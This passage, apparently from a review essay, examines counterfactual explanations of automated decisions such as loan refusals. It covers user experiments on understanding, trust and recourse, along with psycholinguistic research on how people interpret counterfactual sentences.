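minimise cost(a) subject to f(xₐ) = y′

Here a is an action and xₐ is the data the person would have after taking it, including its effects on other features. Working out xₐ requires a causal model, which describes how a change in one feature affects the others. With the rule that a new job resets the years in the job to zero, the explainer would recommend that our applicant aim for 37.5 with the present employer or 45 with a new one. It could also suggest a 30-month loan. Sometimes the effects on other features help the applicant. If a raise also increases savings, and the model counts savings, a smaller raise may be enough.

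Wachter and colleagues thought it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of how, for example, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies depend on each other, and even harder to explain it to the public. Their explainer treats features as independent, though they acknowledged that a change of career could make advice about income wrong. An easier alternative is to learn which features tend to change together. Spreitzer and colleagues tested one method that does this, CARE, and people found its suggestions more practical than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. But CARE also gave five suggestions where the other method gave one, and it held gender and race fixed, so the learned correlations may not explain the difference.

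Even a perfect causal model of the features the bank uses would not include the parent's childcare. Upadhyay and colleagues make this criticism of recourse methods in general and designed an experiment around it.

### An experiment on reapplying

Participants played career counsellors for college students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars. The participant read an explanation of the rejection, presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and chose up to four courses over three semesters. Each course added one star. The plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for a successful plan that took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three, though no successful plan could take fewer than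 two.

The course schedule represented everything a decision model does not know about a person. In the "aligned" version, a student could complete the courses implied by the explanation in two semesters. In the "misaligned" version, those courses took three semesters, but another successful plan took only two.

Upadhyay and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a decision not to hire a student. A counterfactual gave star ratings with which the student would have been hired. Reason codes ranked the three most important skills, similar to the lists that credit scorers already give to refused applicants. A second experiment compared reason codes with bars showing how much each skill mattered, and a third compared them with a pair of counterfactuals. The participants were online workers, and after attention checks the three analyses included 100, 100 and 102 people. Each person used both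 kinds of explanation in their experiment.

| Explanation | Students accepted (with reason codes) | Semesters needed, misaligned schedule (with reason codes) | Participants who preferred it to reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (77.2%) | 2.90 (2.47) | 74% |
| Importance bars | 81.0% (79.2%) | 2.62 (2.52) | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (72.3%) | 2.95 (2.36) | 75% |

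Upadhyay and colleagues had expected a counterfactual to get more students accepted than reason codes would, but the difference was not significant. When the counterfactual's advice did not fit the schedule, it delayed acceptance to an average of 2.90 semesters. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so about nine in ten took three, compared with just under half for reason codes. Most participants simply followed the counterfactual, which worked slightly better than reason codes when its advice happened to fit the schedule (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

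The reason codes left participants more room to adapt. The model was a weighted sum with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a course in the top skill added as much to the score as one course in each of the next two skills combined. Someone who knew the ranking could make a sensible guess at a substitute when a course came too late. The ranking was also the same for every student, but it would be a poorer guide to a model in which the importance of a skill can depend on the other skills.

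The semester averages leave out students who were refused again. This matters most for the pair of counterfactuals. Students shown the pair were accepted about 16 percentage points more often than those given reason codes, but the successful ones waited longer on misaligned schedules. Upadhyay and colleagues give more weight to the delay, but a student for whom a second refusal would be a disaster might well choose the counterfactuals. When only one of the two examples fitted the schedule, participants usually identified it, and the pair then also led to faster acceptance than reason codes (2.13 semesters against 2.34).

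The researchers designed the misaligned schedules so that following the counterfactual's advice would be slow, and no participant was planning their own future, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often counterfactuals mislead real applicants. It does show that people can follow a counterfactual and miss a better option, even when they are paid to look for that option and like the explanation more.

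### Which promises depend on recognition?

The company's interest in secrecy does not depend on whether customers recognise the explanation as counterfactual, since it reveals equally little of the model either way. Trust may not depend on recognition either, because a customer could find a precise number reassuring without realising that it is hypothetical. Warranted trust does depend on it, because a user who mistakes a statement about the model for a fact about borrowers can no longer notice that the model is wrong.

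The argument that counterfactuals are a natural way to explain things depends on the assumption that people will recognise them. If people use counterfactuals to explain things to each other, we have reason to expect them to recognise one in a bank's letter, but this still has to be tested. A bank might satisfy a regulator with a sentence that most customers misread. That would be hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's reasoning, which ties the right to an explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision.

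For understanding and recourse, an applicant has to recognise both that the changed value is hypothetical and that the counterfactual describes the model. Without the first, they won't know that there is something to change, and without the second, they won't know what the change would achieve. In Upadhyay and colleagues' experiment, the feedback made the first easy to recognise because the student's real star ratings were on the screen and the counterfactual was explicitly about being hired.

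Failing to recognise a counterfactual does the most direct harm when a user has grounds to contest a decision. Suppose an applicant earns £45,000 but the bank has recorded £30,000 by mistake, and the bank explains that the model would have approved the loan with an income of £45,000. An applicant who recognises the counterfactual will realise that the bank must have had a lower figure, and can demand a correction and a new decision. If the applicant instead takes £45,000 for the figure on file, they will conclude that the bank's data are right and see no reason to complain.

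## Do counterfactual explanations improve understanding and trust?

Computer scientists have proposed more than 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations but have seldom tested them on people. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on the subject, of which only 21% included a user test. Existing experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the explanations help, partly because researchers have counted different things as understanding and trust.

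### How experiments measure understanding and trust

Researchers often test understanding by having people predict the model's output for new cases, as Warren and colleagues did. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a variation in which participants pick the case that the model will be more confident about. Other researchers set a task that people should do better at if they learn how the model behaves.

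Researchers measure trust either by asking people how much they trust a model or by observing what they do with its advice. A rating can't show whether the trust is warranted. A 4 out of 5 is reasonable for a model that is nearly always right but too high for one that is wrong half the time.

Reliance, or how often people follow the model, has a similar weakness if researchers count only the total. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Anna follows it on 72 of its right answers and 18 of its wrong ones, while Ben follows it on 78 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Both follow the model 90 times, but Anna ends up with 74 correct answers and Ben with 86. To tell them apart, researchers have to include wrong advice and record separately how people respond to it.

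### Predicting a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues' app uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the drinker's stomach was full. Its verdicts come from the Widmark equation, a standard formula for estimating blood alcohol. In the training phase, the 127 participants predicted the verdict for 40 drinkers. After each answer, they saw the correct verdict with either a counterfactual, a "because" sentence or a bare description, depending on their group. In the test phase, they predicted 40 more verdicts without feedback or explanations.

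Over both phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the "because" group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. The advantage was no larger in the test phase than in training. All three groups improved between the phases on gender and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, and none improved on units, weight or duration. This improvement seems to come from practice, since it did not depend on the explanations.

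A counterfactual also contains more information than the other two texts. Someone who reads "3 units instead of 4" learns the app's verdict on two versions of John, while everyone else learns it on one. Over the training phase, that is 80 verdicts instead of 40. The extra verdicts might have helped just as much if they had been presented as ordinary examples, without any "if", but no group saw them that way.

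People who read counterfactuals averaged 27.8 points on the satisfaction scale, compared with 25.9 for the control group, which got no explanation, and 22.8 for people who read "because" sentences. The average trust scores were 26.2, 23.1 and 20.2, in the same order. On both scales, the counterfactual group scored significantly higher than the "because" group but not significantly higher than the control group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals made people trust the app more than no explanation would have.

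Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used the same app in four further experiments and added an unfamiliar one, ChemSafe, an invented app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe's cases were the drink-driving cases with units of alcohol relabelled as pH and body weight as an occupational exposure limit. The explanations gave no exact alternative values. One counterfactual explanation was that Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and the matching causal explanation was that she was under the limit because she drank few units.

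In the first experiment, 177 people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, one at a time, and then predicted the app's verdict on 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals more helpful than "because" sentences in both domains. But their predictions were equally accurate with either, averaging 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. Celar and Byrne had no group without explanations, so their experiments can't show whether either kind helped.

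In the second experiment, 173 new participants imagined that the data described them and decided whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Accuracy here meant agreement with the app, and participants who read counterfactuals were more accurate overall. They agreed more often on eight of the 16 cases but less often on six. Counterfactuals helped when the app's verdict was favourable and "because" sentences when it was unfavourable.

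Celar and Byrne point out that the more helpful sentences mentioned the bad outcome. These were "She would have been over the limit if..." when the drinker was under the limit, and "He was over the limit because..." when the drinker was over it. If that is why they helped, the choice between "if" and "because" affected people's decisions only by determining whether they read about the danger.

The last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, reversed every verdict and explanation. The app classified people as over the limit when the formula put them under it, and the explanations implied that drinking less would make the verdict worse. Participants matched the app's verdicts in 42% of the alcohol cases and 52% of the chemical cases when predicting them, and in 43% and 53% when making their own decisions. Counterfactuals and "because" sentences did equally well.

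Participants matched the reversed app 42% of the time, and since there were only two possible answers, they matched the real formula the other 58%. They were still answering from what they knew about alcohol, even though they had just seen 16 examples of the app's reversed answers. A good part of the 66% in the first experiment probably came from the same knowledge. The chemical cases are a cleaner test of what people learned from the app, and scores on those were barely above chance.

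People also used their knowledge when they rated the explanations. They found the alcohol explanations more helpful than the chemical ones when the app was correct, and less helpful when it was reversed. Ratings can therefore reflect an explanation's quality if readers can check it themselves. Credit applicants are usually less able to do so, like the participants who saw the chemical explanations.

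### Learning to feed aliens

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) uses an invented game so that players have no prior knowledge to rely on. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree predicts from their choice how much the pack will grow or shrink. There are 12 rounds, and after every second round players see their last two choices and the results. The counterfactual group also sees a combination that would have done better.

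In the first experiment, the pack grew with the number of leaves from plant 2, up to five, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. Among the 39 players left after exclusions, the counterfactual group had significantly larger packs from round 9. No one in the control group had a pack above the minimum of two aliens in the final round. The counterfactual group was also better at identifying afterwards which plants mattered, with 3.0 correct judgements out of five compared with 1.9 in the control group.

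A second experiment with 43 players used an easier rule that involved only two plants. Players given counterfactuals again did better, this time from round 5, but the two groups were equally good at naming the relevant plants.

Players can grow the pack without working out the rule, because each counterfactual contains a better answer that they can simply enter in the next round. The size of the pack is therefore a doubtful measure of understanding, and the players' answers about the plants are a better one. The result still has some value, because a loan applicant may be quite happy to follow advice without understanding the model.

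In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) varied whether the counterfactuals described better or worse results. They recruited 161 players and analysed 158. One group read "Your result would have been BETTER if you had selected:" followed by a combination, and another read the same sentence with "WORSE". A mixed group saw one of each, and a control group saw only its past choices. The "better" group had larger packs than the control group from round 4, the "worse" group from round 7 and the mixed group from round 8. The mixed group eventually overtook the control group, but the "worse" group did no better than the control group.

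Kuhl and colleagues attribute this to "regulatory fit", a match between the explanation and what the person is trying to do. Copying would produce much the same pattern, because players can avoid a worse combination but gain nothing by using it as their next move. The answers about the plants give some support to each view. The "better" group made 6.6 correct judgements out of ten and the "worse" group 5.2, a significant difference, so the direction of the counterfactuals affected players' knowledge too. But the control group scored 6.7, so there is no sign that counterfactuals taught players more about the plants than playing did. The control group's score is probably too high, because many of its players answered "I do not know" and the researchers left those answers out.

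The advantage of "better" counterfactuals is compatible with Celar and Byrne's finding that it helped to mention the bad outcome, because the goals were different. Someone deciding whether to drive wants to know where the danger starts, while someone feeding aliens wants a larger pack. In both cases, people did better when the explanation was about the outcome they were concerned with.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) used a further version of the game to test plausibility. Kuhl and colleagues gave one group the closest counterfactuals and restricted the other group's to combinations in the training data. They expected the restricted counterfactuals to help players more because they represent the data better. Among the 74 players analysed, the group with the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds. The groups did not differ in their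 ratings or in how well they named the plants.

This is some evidence for the smallest change, but the setting was unusual. Players did not know what aliens normally eat, so realistic examples could not seem more sensible to them than unrealistic ones. The realistic examples also differed more from what players had chosen, which may have made them harder to learn from. People who know something about loans might well react differently to a suggestion that no real borrower has ever followed.

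### Estimating house prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactuals on a harder problem. They trained a random forest to predict Dutch house prices from ten features, and 236 online participants worked with it in three blocks of trials. One group saw no explanations, and a second saw SHAP importance scores. A third saw single-point counterfactuals, which give one altered house that the model would price €50,000 lower. The fourth saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. For example, a single-point counterfactual might show that the price would be lower with a living area of 95 square metres, where an interval counterfactual would give a range of 90 to 100.

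In the first block, participants saw the model's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. People given interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than the control group, but people given single-point counterfactuals or importance scores did not. In the second block, participants estimated both the true price and the model's price before seeing the answers and the explanation. The groups did not differ on either estimate. In each trial of the third block, participants chose whether they or the model would estimate the price, and their chance of winning a gift card depended on the errors. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group when all ten features were visible, but not when the researchers hid three of them.

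Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals improve both understanding and "demonstrated trust", meaning trust that people show by relying on the model. They measure understanding by the errors in participants' estimates in the first block. But participants could see the model's price, and the model was generally better at the task than they were. Moving an estimate towards that price would usually have improved it, even if the participant didn't understand how the model had set the price. Men made larger errors than women and also chose the model less often, as one would expect if the errors partly measured reliance on the model.

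In the second block, which was closer to the usual prediction test, no kind of explanation helped. It seems that interval counterfactuals changed how people used the model's prices, but the evidence that people understood the model better is weak.

The contrast between interval and single-point counterfactuals is also less sharp than it sounds. On a standardised scale, interval counterfactuals reduced errors by 0.164 (p < 0.05) and single-point ones by 0.123 (p = 0.079). Only the interval result was statistically significant at the conventional threshold, but the two kinds of counterfactual did not differ significantly from each other. A larger study might find that both help a little.

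People made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so choosing the model more often helped on average. But Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the additional trust was warranted, because they didn't vary the model's accuracy.

### When the advice is wrong

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, studied how people respond to wrong advice. Seven therapists and ten laypeople assessed how well stroke survivors moved, with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. Each person used both feature-importance explanations and counterfactuals, which described how an abnormal movement would have to change to count as normal. Lee and Chew expected people to examine the model's output more critically if they had to think about what would change it.

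Right outputs improved people's assessments and wrong outputs made them worse, whether the explanation was feature importance or a counterfactual. Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with feature importance. Counterfactuals also led to smaller losses in F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Wrong outputs lowered laypeople's F1 by 18.0 points with feature importance and 14.0 with counterfactuals, and therapists' F1 by 8.6 and 2.8 points.

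The participants nevertheless preferred the explanation that protected them less. In a summary of the study, Lee (2023) reports that both therapists and laypeople rated feature importance higher for usefulness and trust, found it less tiring and frustrating, and were more willing to use it. Ratings alone would have led the researchers to recommend the wrong explanation for this purpose. The study had only 17 participants, though, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger one.

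A much larger experiment produced a less encouraging result. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, analysed the answers of 559 online workers, who each estimated how likely 30 real defendants were to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and a second also saw a model's risk score from 0 to 10. Two groups saw the score with three counterfactuals from DiCE, and two saw it with SHAP explanations. The counterfactuals could change any of the model's six features in the "diverse" DiCE group, but only age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge in the "selective" one.

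All the groups with a risk score did better than the group without one, but none did as well as the model. The score alone closed 56% of the gap between unaided participants and the model. With an explanation added, the figure was 45% for diverse counterfactuals, 38% for selective ones, and 54% and 47% for the two kinds of SHAP explanation. No explanation produced a statistically significant improvement over the score alone.

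When the model was wrong, only people who saw the diverse counterfactuals did better than people who saw the score without an explanation. They were also the only group whose opinions of the model's accuracy matched its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Ibrahim and colleagues compared five groups on many outcomes, so a couple of isolated results at the 5% level could be due to chance. But the advantage on wrong outputs agrees with what Lee and Chew found.

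In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the diverse group did better where the model was wrong but no better overall, which suggests that it did worse where the model was right. The group may simply have trusted the model less. Someone who discounts everything a model recommends will be misled less often by its mistakes, but will also ignore good advice. People with warranted trust would have done better where the model was wrong without doing worse where it was right.

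Participants' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate significantly with their performance in any group. One participant complained that the counterfactuals showed how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why it had decided as it did. Another had started to ignore them because the examples were too different from the defendant, with huge numbers of convictions or extreme differences in age. The DiCE examples here were randomly generated and did not have to be the closest ones, so some of the disappointing result may be due to the explainer.

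Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, studied the effects of gender-biased advice. Participants played hiring managers and made 60 choices between two candidates: 20 alone, 20 with recommendations from an "AI assistant", and 20 alone again. They saw each candidate's photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. Whenever a man competed with a woman, the assistant recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half. Some participants also read a counterfactual, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

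The 294 people in the main analysis followed the assistant about 70% of the time. Counterfactuals made no significant difference to how often they followed it or how much they trusted it. Only eight people noticed any systematic bias.

What people did afterwards, however, differed. Kuhl and Bush compared how 130 participants chose between equally qualified candidates before and after the assistant's recommendations. People who had seen no explanations moved towards the assistant's bias, so those with a male-biased assistant chose more men. People who had read counterfactuals moved in the opposite direction. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked resistance, perhaps without people being aware of it. They do not present this as a success, since participants may only have exchanged one bias for another. Each of the four groups in this analysis had only 31 to 37 people,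 so the reversal needs to be replicated.

The counterfactuals in this experiment were also false. The assistant followed a simple rule that always favoured one gender, so a higher education score would not have changed its recommendation. The researchers designed it this way to control exactly what participants saw. An untrue explanation of a discriminatory system did not change participants' trust, and nothing in their ratings indicated that anything was wrong.

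### Where the results agree and where they clash

In the table below, "similar" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

| Experiment | Counterfactuals compared with | Performance | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | No explanation | Better | Similar |
| Warren and colleagues | "Because" sentences | Similar | Higher |
| Celar and Byrne, predicting a correct app | "Because" sentences | Similar | Higher |
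| Celar and Byrne, own decisions with a correct app | "Because" sentences | Better | Similar |
| Kuhl and colleagues, first Alien Zoo experiment | No explanation | Better | Higher for helpfulness |
| Kuhl and colleagues, "better" combinations | No explanation | Better | Similar |
| Röber and colleagues, single-point | No explanation | Similar | Not collected |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, diverse | Unexplained score | Similar overall, better when the model was wrong | No comparison |
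| Lee and Chew | Feature importance | Better when the model was wrong | Lower |
| Kuhl and Bush | No explanation | Similar agreement with biased advice | Similar |

People tend to prefer counterfactuals to "because" sentences, and about three quarters of the participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' internship experiment preferred them to reason codes. There is less evidence that people prefer counterfactuals to no explanation. It comes mainly from the first Alien Zoo experiment, where players rated the feedback's helpfulness at 3.7 out of 5 with counterfactuals and 1.8 without. However, players in the control group were more inclined to say they understood the feedback, presumably because theirs was a list of their own choices, which is easy to understand.

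Feature importance is a stronger alternative to counterfactuals. Besides the evidence from Lee and Chew's participants, there is a study, cited by Kuhl and colleagues, in which people preferred feature rankings to counterfactuals after a favourable decision but had no clear preference after an unfavourable one.

People don't necessarily perform better with counterfactual explanations, even when they prefer them. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app for people with diabetes. Participants who read contrastive rules thought they understood the app better than a control group did, but they predicted its advice no more accurately and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. *ACTER* (2024) reports a similar gap for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. People rated counterfactual explanations of an agent's failures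 as more useful, detailed and actionable than another kind of explanation, but were no better at identifying and correcting the failures.

The results for performance clash more openly, and three differences between the experiments could explain much of this.

The clearest difference between studies that found large effects and those that found small ones is whether the explanation contains something people can use directly. Counterfactuals had their largest effects in the Alien Zoo game, where they showed players a better next move. The effects are small or absent when people have to apply what they have learned to new cases without help. Warren and colleagues found a gain of under five percentage points, and Röber and colleagues found none.

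The counterfactuals also differed in how much new information they gave. Warren and colleagues' gave exact values close to the point where the verdict changes. Celar and Byrne's only mentioned "more" or "fewer" units, which readers could often have guessed, and readers' predictions were no better than with "because" sentences. The model in the housing study used ten features and predicted a price instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so a single altered example showed very little of what it does.

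Counterfactual explanations have worked better than no explanation in several experiments, but they seldom work better than another explanation that identifies the same feature. Part of their benefit may come from directing attention to a relevant feature, which a "because" sentence also does.

### Did participants know that the values were hypothetical?

Most of these researchers checked whether participants were paying attention, but someone who took the hypothetical values for facts could have passed all of their checks. Warren and colleagues used four attention checks and asked people to pick out the app's five features from a list of ten. Celar and Byrne used similar checks. In the Alien Zoo, players had to type in the current number of aliens, and in the survey they rated how well they understood the feedback. Ibrahim and colleagues gave participants a tutorial on the legal terms and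 the risk score, and put attention checks in their surveys.

In some experiments, this probably did not happen. Alien Zoo players saw their own choices next to a sentence that began "Your result would have been BETTER if". Kuhl and Bush's counterfactuals did not include an invented score that participants could have mistaken for a real one. Liedeker and colleagues' participants only rated explanations, but the researchers introduced them to counterfactuals with a worked example from credit data and highlighted the changed features.

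In the drink-driving experiment, a misreading could have gone unnoticed, because a participant who believed that John really drank 3 units would still have learned that the app puts such a person under the limit.

A misreading could have done the most harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, because participants were judging strangers from a file. At least some of them recognised the counterfactuals. One objected that the algorithm would have given a lower score to a defendant with *more* juvenile charges "than he really had". Another lowered the estimate for defendants who were close to the age at which the model's score would have dropped. But a few comments can't show how everyone else read the examples. For defendants with low scores, the three examples described someone the model would have scored as high-risk, perhaps with additional convictions. A participant who thought those convictions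 were real would have had a reason to raise the estimate, and in the averages this would have looked like an unhelpful explanation.

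## How well do people grasp counterfactual statements in ordinary language?

Psychologists were studying counterfactual sentences decades before anyone used them to explain AI decisions. In "If she had left earlier, she would have caught the train," the speaker states that leaving earlier would have been enough. The listener also infers that she left too late and missed the train. Readers of an AI explanation make the same kind of inference when they recognise that a value in it is hypothetical and not the actual one.

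### Two possibilities in mind

Ruth Byrne and Philip Johnson-Laird hold that people understand a counterfactual such as "If she had left early, she would have caught the train" by thinking of two possibilities, one in which she leaves early and catches the train and another in which she leaves late and misses it. According to Byrne's *Counterfactual Thought* (2016), people also keep track of which possibility is real and which is imagined. With the plain conditional "If she left early, she caught the train", the speaker doesn't claim to know when she left, and people at first think only of her leaving early and catching the train.

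Suppose people read either "If she had left early, she would have caught the train" or "If she left early, she caught the train", and then learn that she missed the train. It follows from either sentence that she did not leave early, but people draw this conclusion more often from the first, the counterfactual, as we would expect if it had already made them think of her missing the train. Reading times also support this explanation. People read that there were no roses and no lilies faster after "If there had been roses, there would have been lilies" than after "If there were roses, there were lilies". They read that there were roses and lilies equally fast after both.

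Jonathan Evans and David Over disagree with this account. They think people evaluate both kinds of sentence by supposing that the "if" part is true and asking what would follow. A counterfactual may also suggest that the "if" part is false, but they treat that as a matter of conversation, outside their theory. If nobody can understand a counterfactual without thinking of the actual situation, readers of AI explanations should rarely mistake hypothetical values for facts, but if thinking of the actual situation takes an extra inference, some readers won't make it.

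### How many people infer that the event did not happen?

In 2002, Thompson and Byrne asked people what, if anything, a speaker had meant to imply with a conditional. *Indicatives, Subjunctives, and the Falsity of the Antecedent* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Collins, 2021) reports that with counterfactuals, 48% of participants said the speaker meant to imply that the "if" part was false, and 47% said the same of the "then" part. With plain conditionals, only 2% and 1% did. According to a review, *Understanding Counterfactuality* (Kulakova and Nieuwland, 2016), the share was about half for counterfactuals that linked one person's trip to another's for no obvious reason, and rose to 67% for those that described causes or definitions, such as "If the butter had been heated, then it would have melted".

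The verb forms clearly matter, since hardly anyone drew the conclusion from a plain "if". But between a third and a half of the participants did not report it when given the counterfactual either. They may have assumed that the butter was still solid without regarding this as the speaker's message.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Collins obtained a similar figure with a different method. They showed 78 online participants pictures of rooms with remarks by an invented speaker, Dennis. In one condition, no surfboard stood against the bedroom wall, and Dennis remarked that if there had been a surfboard in the bedroom, it would have stood there. Participants chose whether Dennis believed that there was a surfboard, disbelieved it, or did neither. The most common answer, "disbelieves", made up only 46% of the total. A grey box hid another part of each picture, so some participants may have thought a surfboard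 could be behind it.

Memory experiments show that some people infer the facts implied by a counterfactual without being asked to. In *Information amplified*, Samuel Fillenbaum (1974) had 110 undergraduates read sentences such as "If he had caught the plane he would have arrived on time", and later asked which sentences they had seen before. They wrongly recognised "He didn't catch the plane" more often than unrelated new sentences. In a second experiment, 92 students also confused counterfactuals with the corresponding "because" sentences. These mistakes are reassuring, because the students had forgotten the wording but remembered the facts. Kulakova and Nieuwland point out that Fillenbaum did not include plain conditionals for comparison.

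People can also make the opposite mistake, even about their own behaviour. Byrne describes an experiment in which participants chose one of two actions, such as clapping their hands or snapping their fingers, and later imagined that they had chosen the other. They falsely remembered performing the imagined actions more often than actions they had not imagined, and older adults did so more than younger ones.

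### Where listeners look

In *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019) tracked students' eyes while they listened to short stories in Spanish. In one story, María is queuing in a fruit shop and overhears either "if there are oranges, then there are pears" or "if there had been oranges, then there would have been pears". The screen shows oranges and pears, the same fruit crossed out, and apples and strawberries in the same two versions. People tend to look at what they are thinking about, so listeners who infer that the shop has no oranges should look at the crossed-out oranges.

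On average, they began to do so about half a second after the start of the word "oranges". But across three experiments, one using printed words instead of pictures, 33 of the 63 participants looked more at the crossed-out fruit than at the intact fruit when they heard a counterfactual. The other 30 looked mainly at the intact oranges and pears, as they did after a plain conditional.

Orenes and colleagues found the same split when they dropped the instruction to look at whatever matched the meaning of the story, so misunderstanding that instruction cannot explain it. They suggest that some people have less working memory to spare for a second possibility, or process the sentence superficially and look at whatever it mentions. Kulakova and Nieuwland (2016) measured brain responses in *Pragmatic skills predict online counterfactual comprehension* and linked the differences to how well people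 work out what a speaker means.

The individual results also fit the two-possibilities account less closely than the average does. Only 14 of the 63 participants divided their attention between the intact and the crossed-out fruit, while 19 looked mainly at the crossed-out fruit. However, people can think about something without looking at it.

The experiment's design is another reason not to conclude that half of all listeners miss the point of a counterfactual. In half of the versions with a counterfactual, María then discovered that there *were* oranges and pears. Participants heard 18 counterfactuals each, and some may have learned that the verb forms were a poor guide to what was in the shop. They also had no other information about what was there. Orenes and colleagues expect that more people would think of the actual situation if they already knew the facts.

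### Reading on after a counterfactual

Readers who know the facts use them immediately. In a reading experiment by Stewart and colleagues, people first learned that Darren was not athletic, that he was very athletic, or that he enjoyed meeting new people. They then read a sentence beginning "If Darren had been athletic", and read the end of that clause fastest when they knew he was not athletic. With a plain conditional, contradictory information did not slow them down. Readers evidently expect the "if" part of a counterfactual to be false and notice when it is true.

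It is less clear whether people keep the facts in mind as they read further. Heather Ferguson had people read "If Joanne had remembered her umbrella, she would have avoided the rain", followed by a statement that Joanne's hair was either wet or dry. Only "wet" fits what happened, yet people generally read both words at the same speed. After a factual version with "because", they slowed down at the word that didn't fit. An early measure did show that readers of the counterfactual noticed the mismatch, since they were more likely to go back and reread. Ferguson proposes that keeping two possibilities in mind leaves less attention for inconsistencies. Kulakova and Nieuwland suggest that readers may have found it hard to switch back from an imagined scenario to the facts.

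Recordings of brain activity show a similar pattern. About 400 milliseconds after a word, the brain produces an electrical response called the N400, which is larger when the word is harder to fit into its context. Ferguson and Cane (2015) found no larger N400 when a factual sentence contradicted what a counterfactual had implied, even among people with good working memory. But when participants had time to complete the sentences themselves, their completions were consistent with the facts.

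Readers very readily accept the supposition in a counterfactual. Nieuwland and Martin (2012) used sentences about which country would have reached the moon first if NASA had not developed the Apollo project. The N400, a brain response that is typically larger when a word is harder to process in its context, was larger for "America", the true historical answer, than for "Russia". Readers even had no more difficulty with the word "water" in "If dogs had gills, Dobermans would breathe under water" than in a true sentence about tuna.

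Other experiments suggest that readers soon leave the imagined situation behind. In a story used by Manuel de Vega and colleagues, John is typing a report in his office and would have gone to a café if he had had time. People recognised words from the original situation, such as "type", faster after such a counterfactual than after reading that the character had actually gone somewhere else. This difference appeared a second and a half after the sentence, but not after half a second. However, these stories always continued with the facts, so participants had no reason to keep the café in mind.

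Some results depend on small details of wording. Ferguson and Sanford (2008) gave people a sentence about how cheap cats would be to look after if they were vegetarians, and then one about families feeding their cat carrots or fish. In one experiment, total reading times did not differ between the two foods. When they repeated it with "would" in place of "could", people spent longer on "carrots", the word that fitted the supposition, than on "fish".

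Kulakova and Nieuwland conclude that the evidence for two meanings being active at once is still indirect. They also see the research as circular, because psychologists write sentences that have two meanings by definition, then treat any extra reading effort as a sign that readers represent both. Evcen and Wittenberg (2022) still describe the evidence as mixed, and attribute part of the confusion to the causal stories in the test sentences, which can vary in their own plausibility.

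For AI explanations, the difference between being able to work out the facts and doing so unprompted matters more than simultaneous activation. Many people infer the facts from a counterfactual when they have enough time and are asked directly. The reading experiments provide much weaker evidence that everyone does so as they read.

### The cues that mark a counterfactual

In English, the main cue is "had" in the "if" part combined with "would have" in the other part. "Had left" normally places one past event before another, but in the sentence about the train it expresses distance from reality. Skovgaard-Olsen and Collins describe how a listener might infer from this that she did not leave early. A speaker who thought she had left early could have said so, and one who was unsure could have said "if she left early". By choosing the more elaborate form, the speaker suggests that she didn't.

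A counterfactual can suggest that the speaker doubts its if-clause, but the speaker can withdraw that suggestion. In the standard example, a doctor argues that Jones *did* take arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would have exactly the symptoms he has. To test how firmly the verb forms commit a speaker, Skovgaard-Olsen and Collins showed 93 people dialogues in which Samuel utters a counterfactual about, say, a surfboard and adds that he is not suggesting he doubts there is one. A second character accuses him of contradicting himself. Participants rated their agreement with the accusation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median rating was 2, compared with 5 when Samuel took back something he had asserted.

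The verb forms are therefore not enough to mark a counterfactual, and Byrne notes that they aren't necessary either, since Chinese speakers express counterfactuals without them. A past tense alone is an even weaker sign, since "If I had a problem, I always went to my grandmother" is about real problems. Listeners also rely on the facts they know, as Stewart's readers did with Darren, and on the topic of the conversation. Evcen and Wittenberg propose that people focus on either the imagined situation or the actual one depending on the question under discussion.

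### What happens to the cues in a loan file

Swann asked for 36 months, and the model would have predicted adequate solvency for 26. Here are four ways to display this:

| What the reader sees | What shows that 26 is hypothetical |
|---|---|
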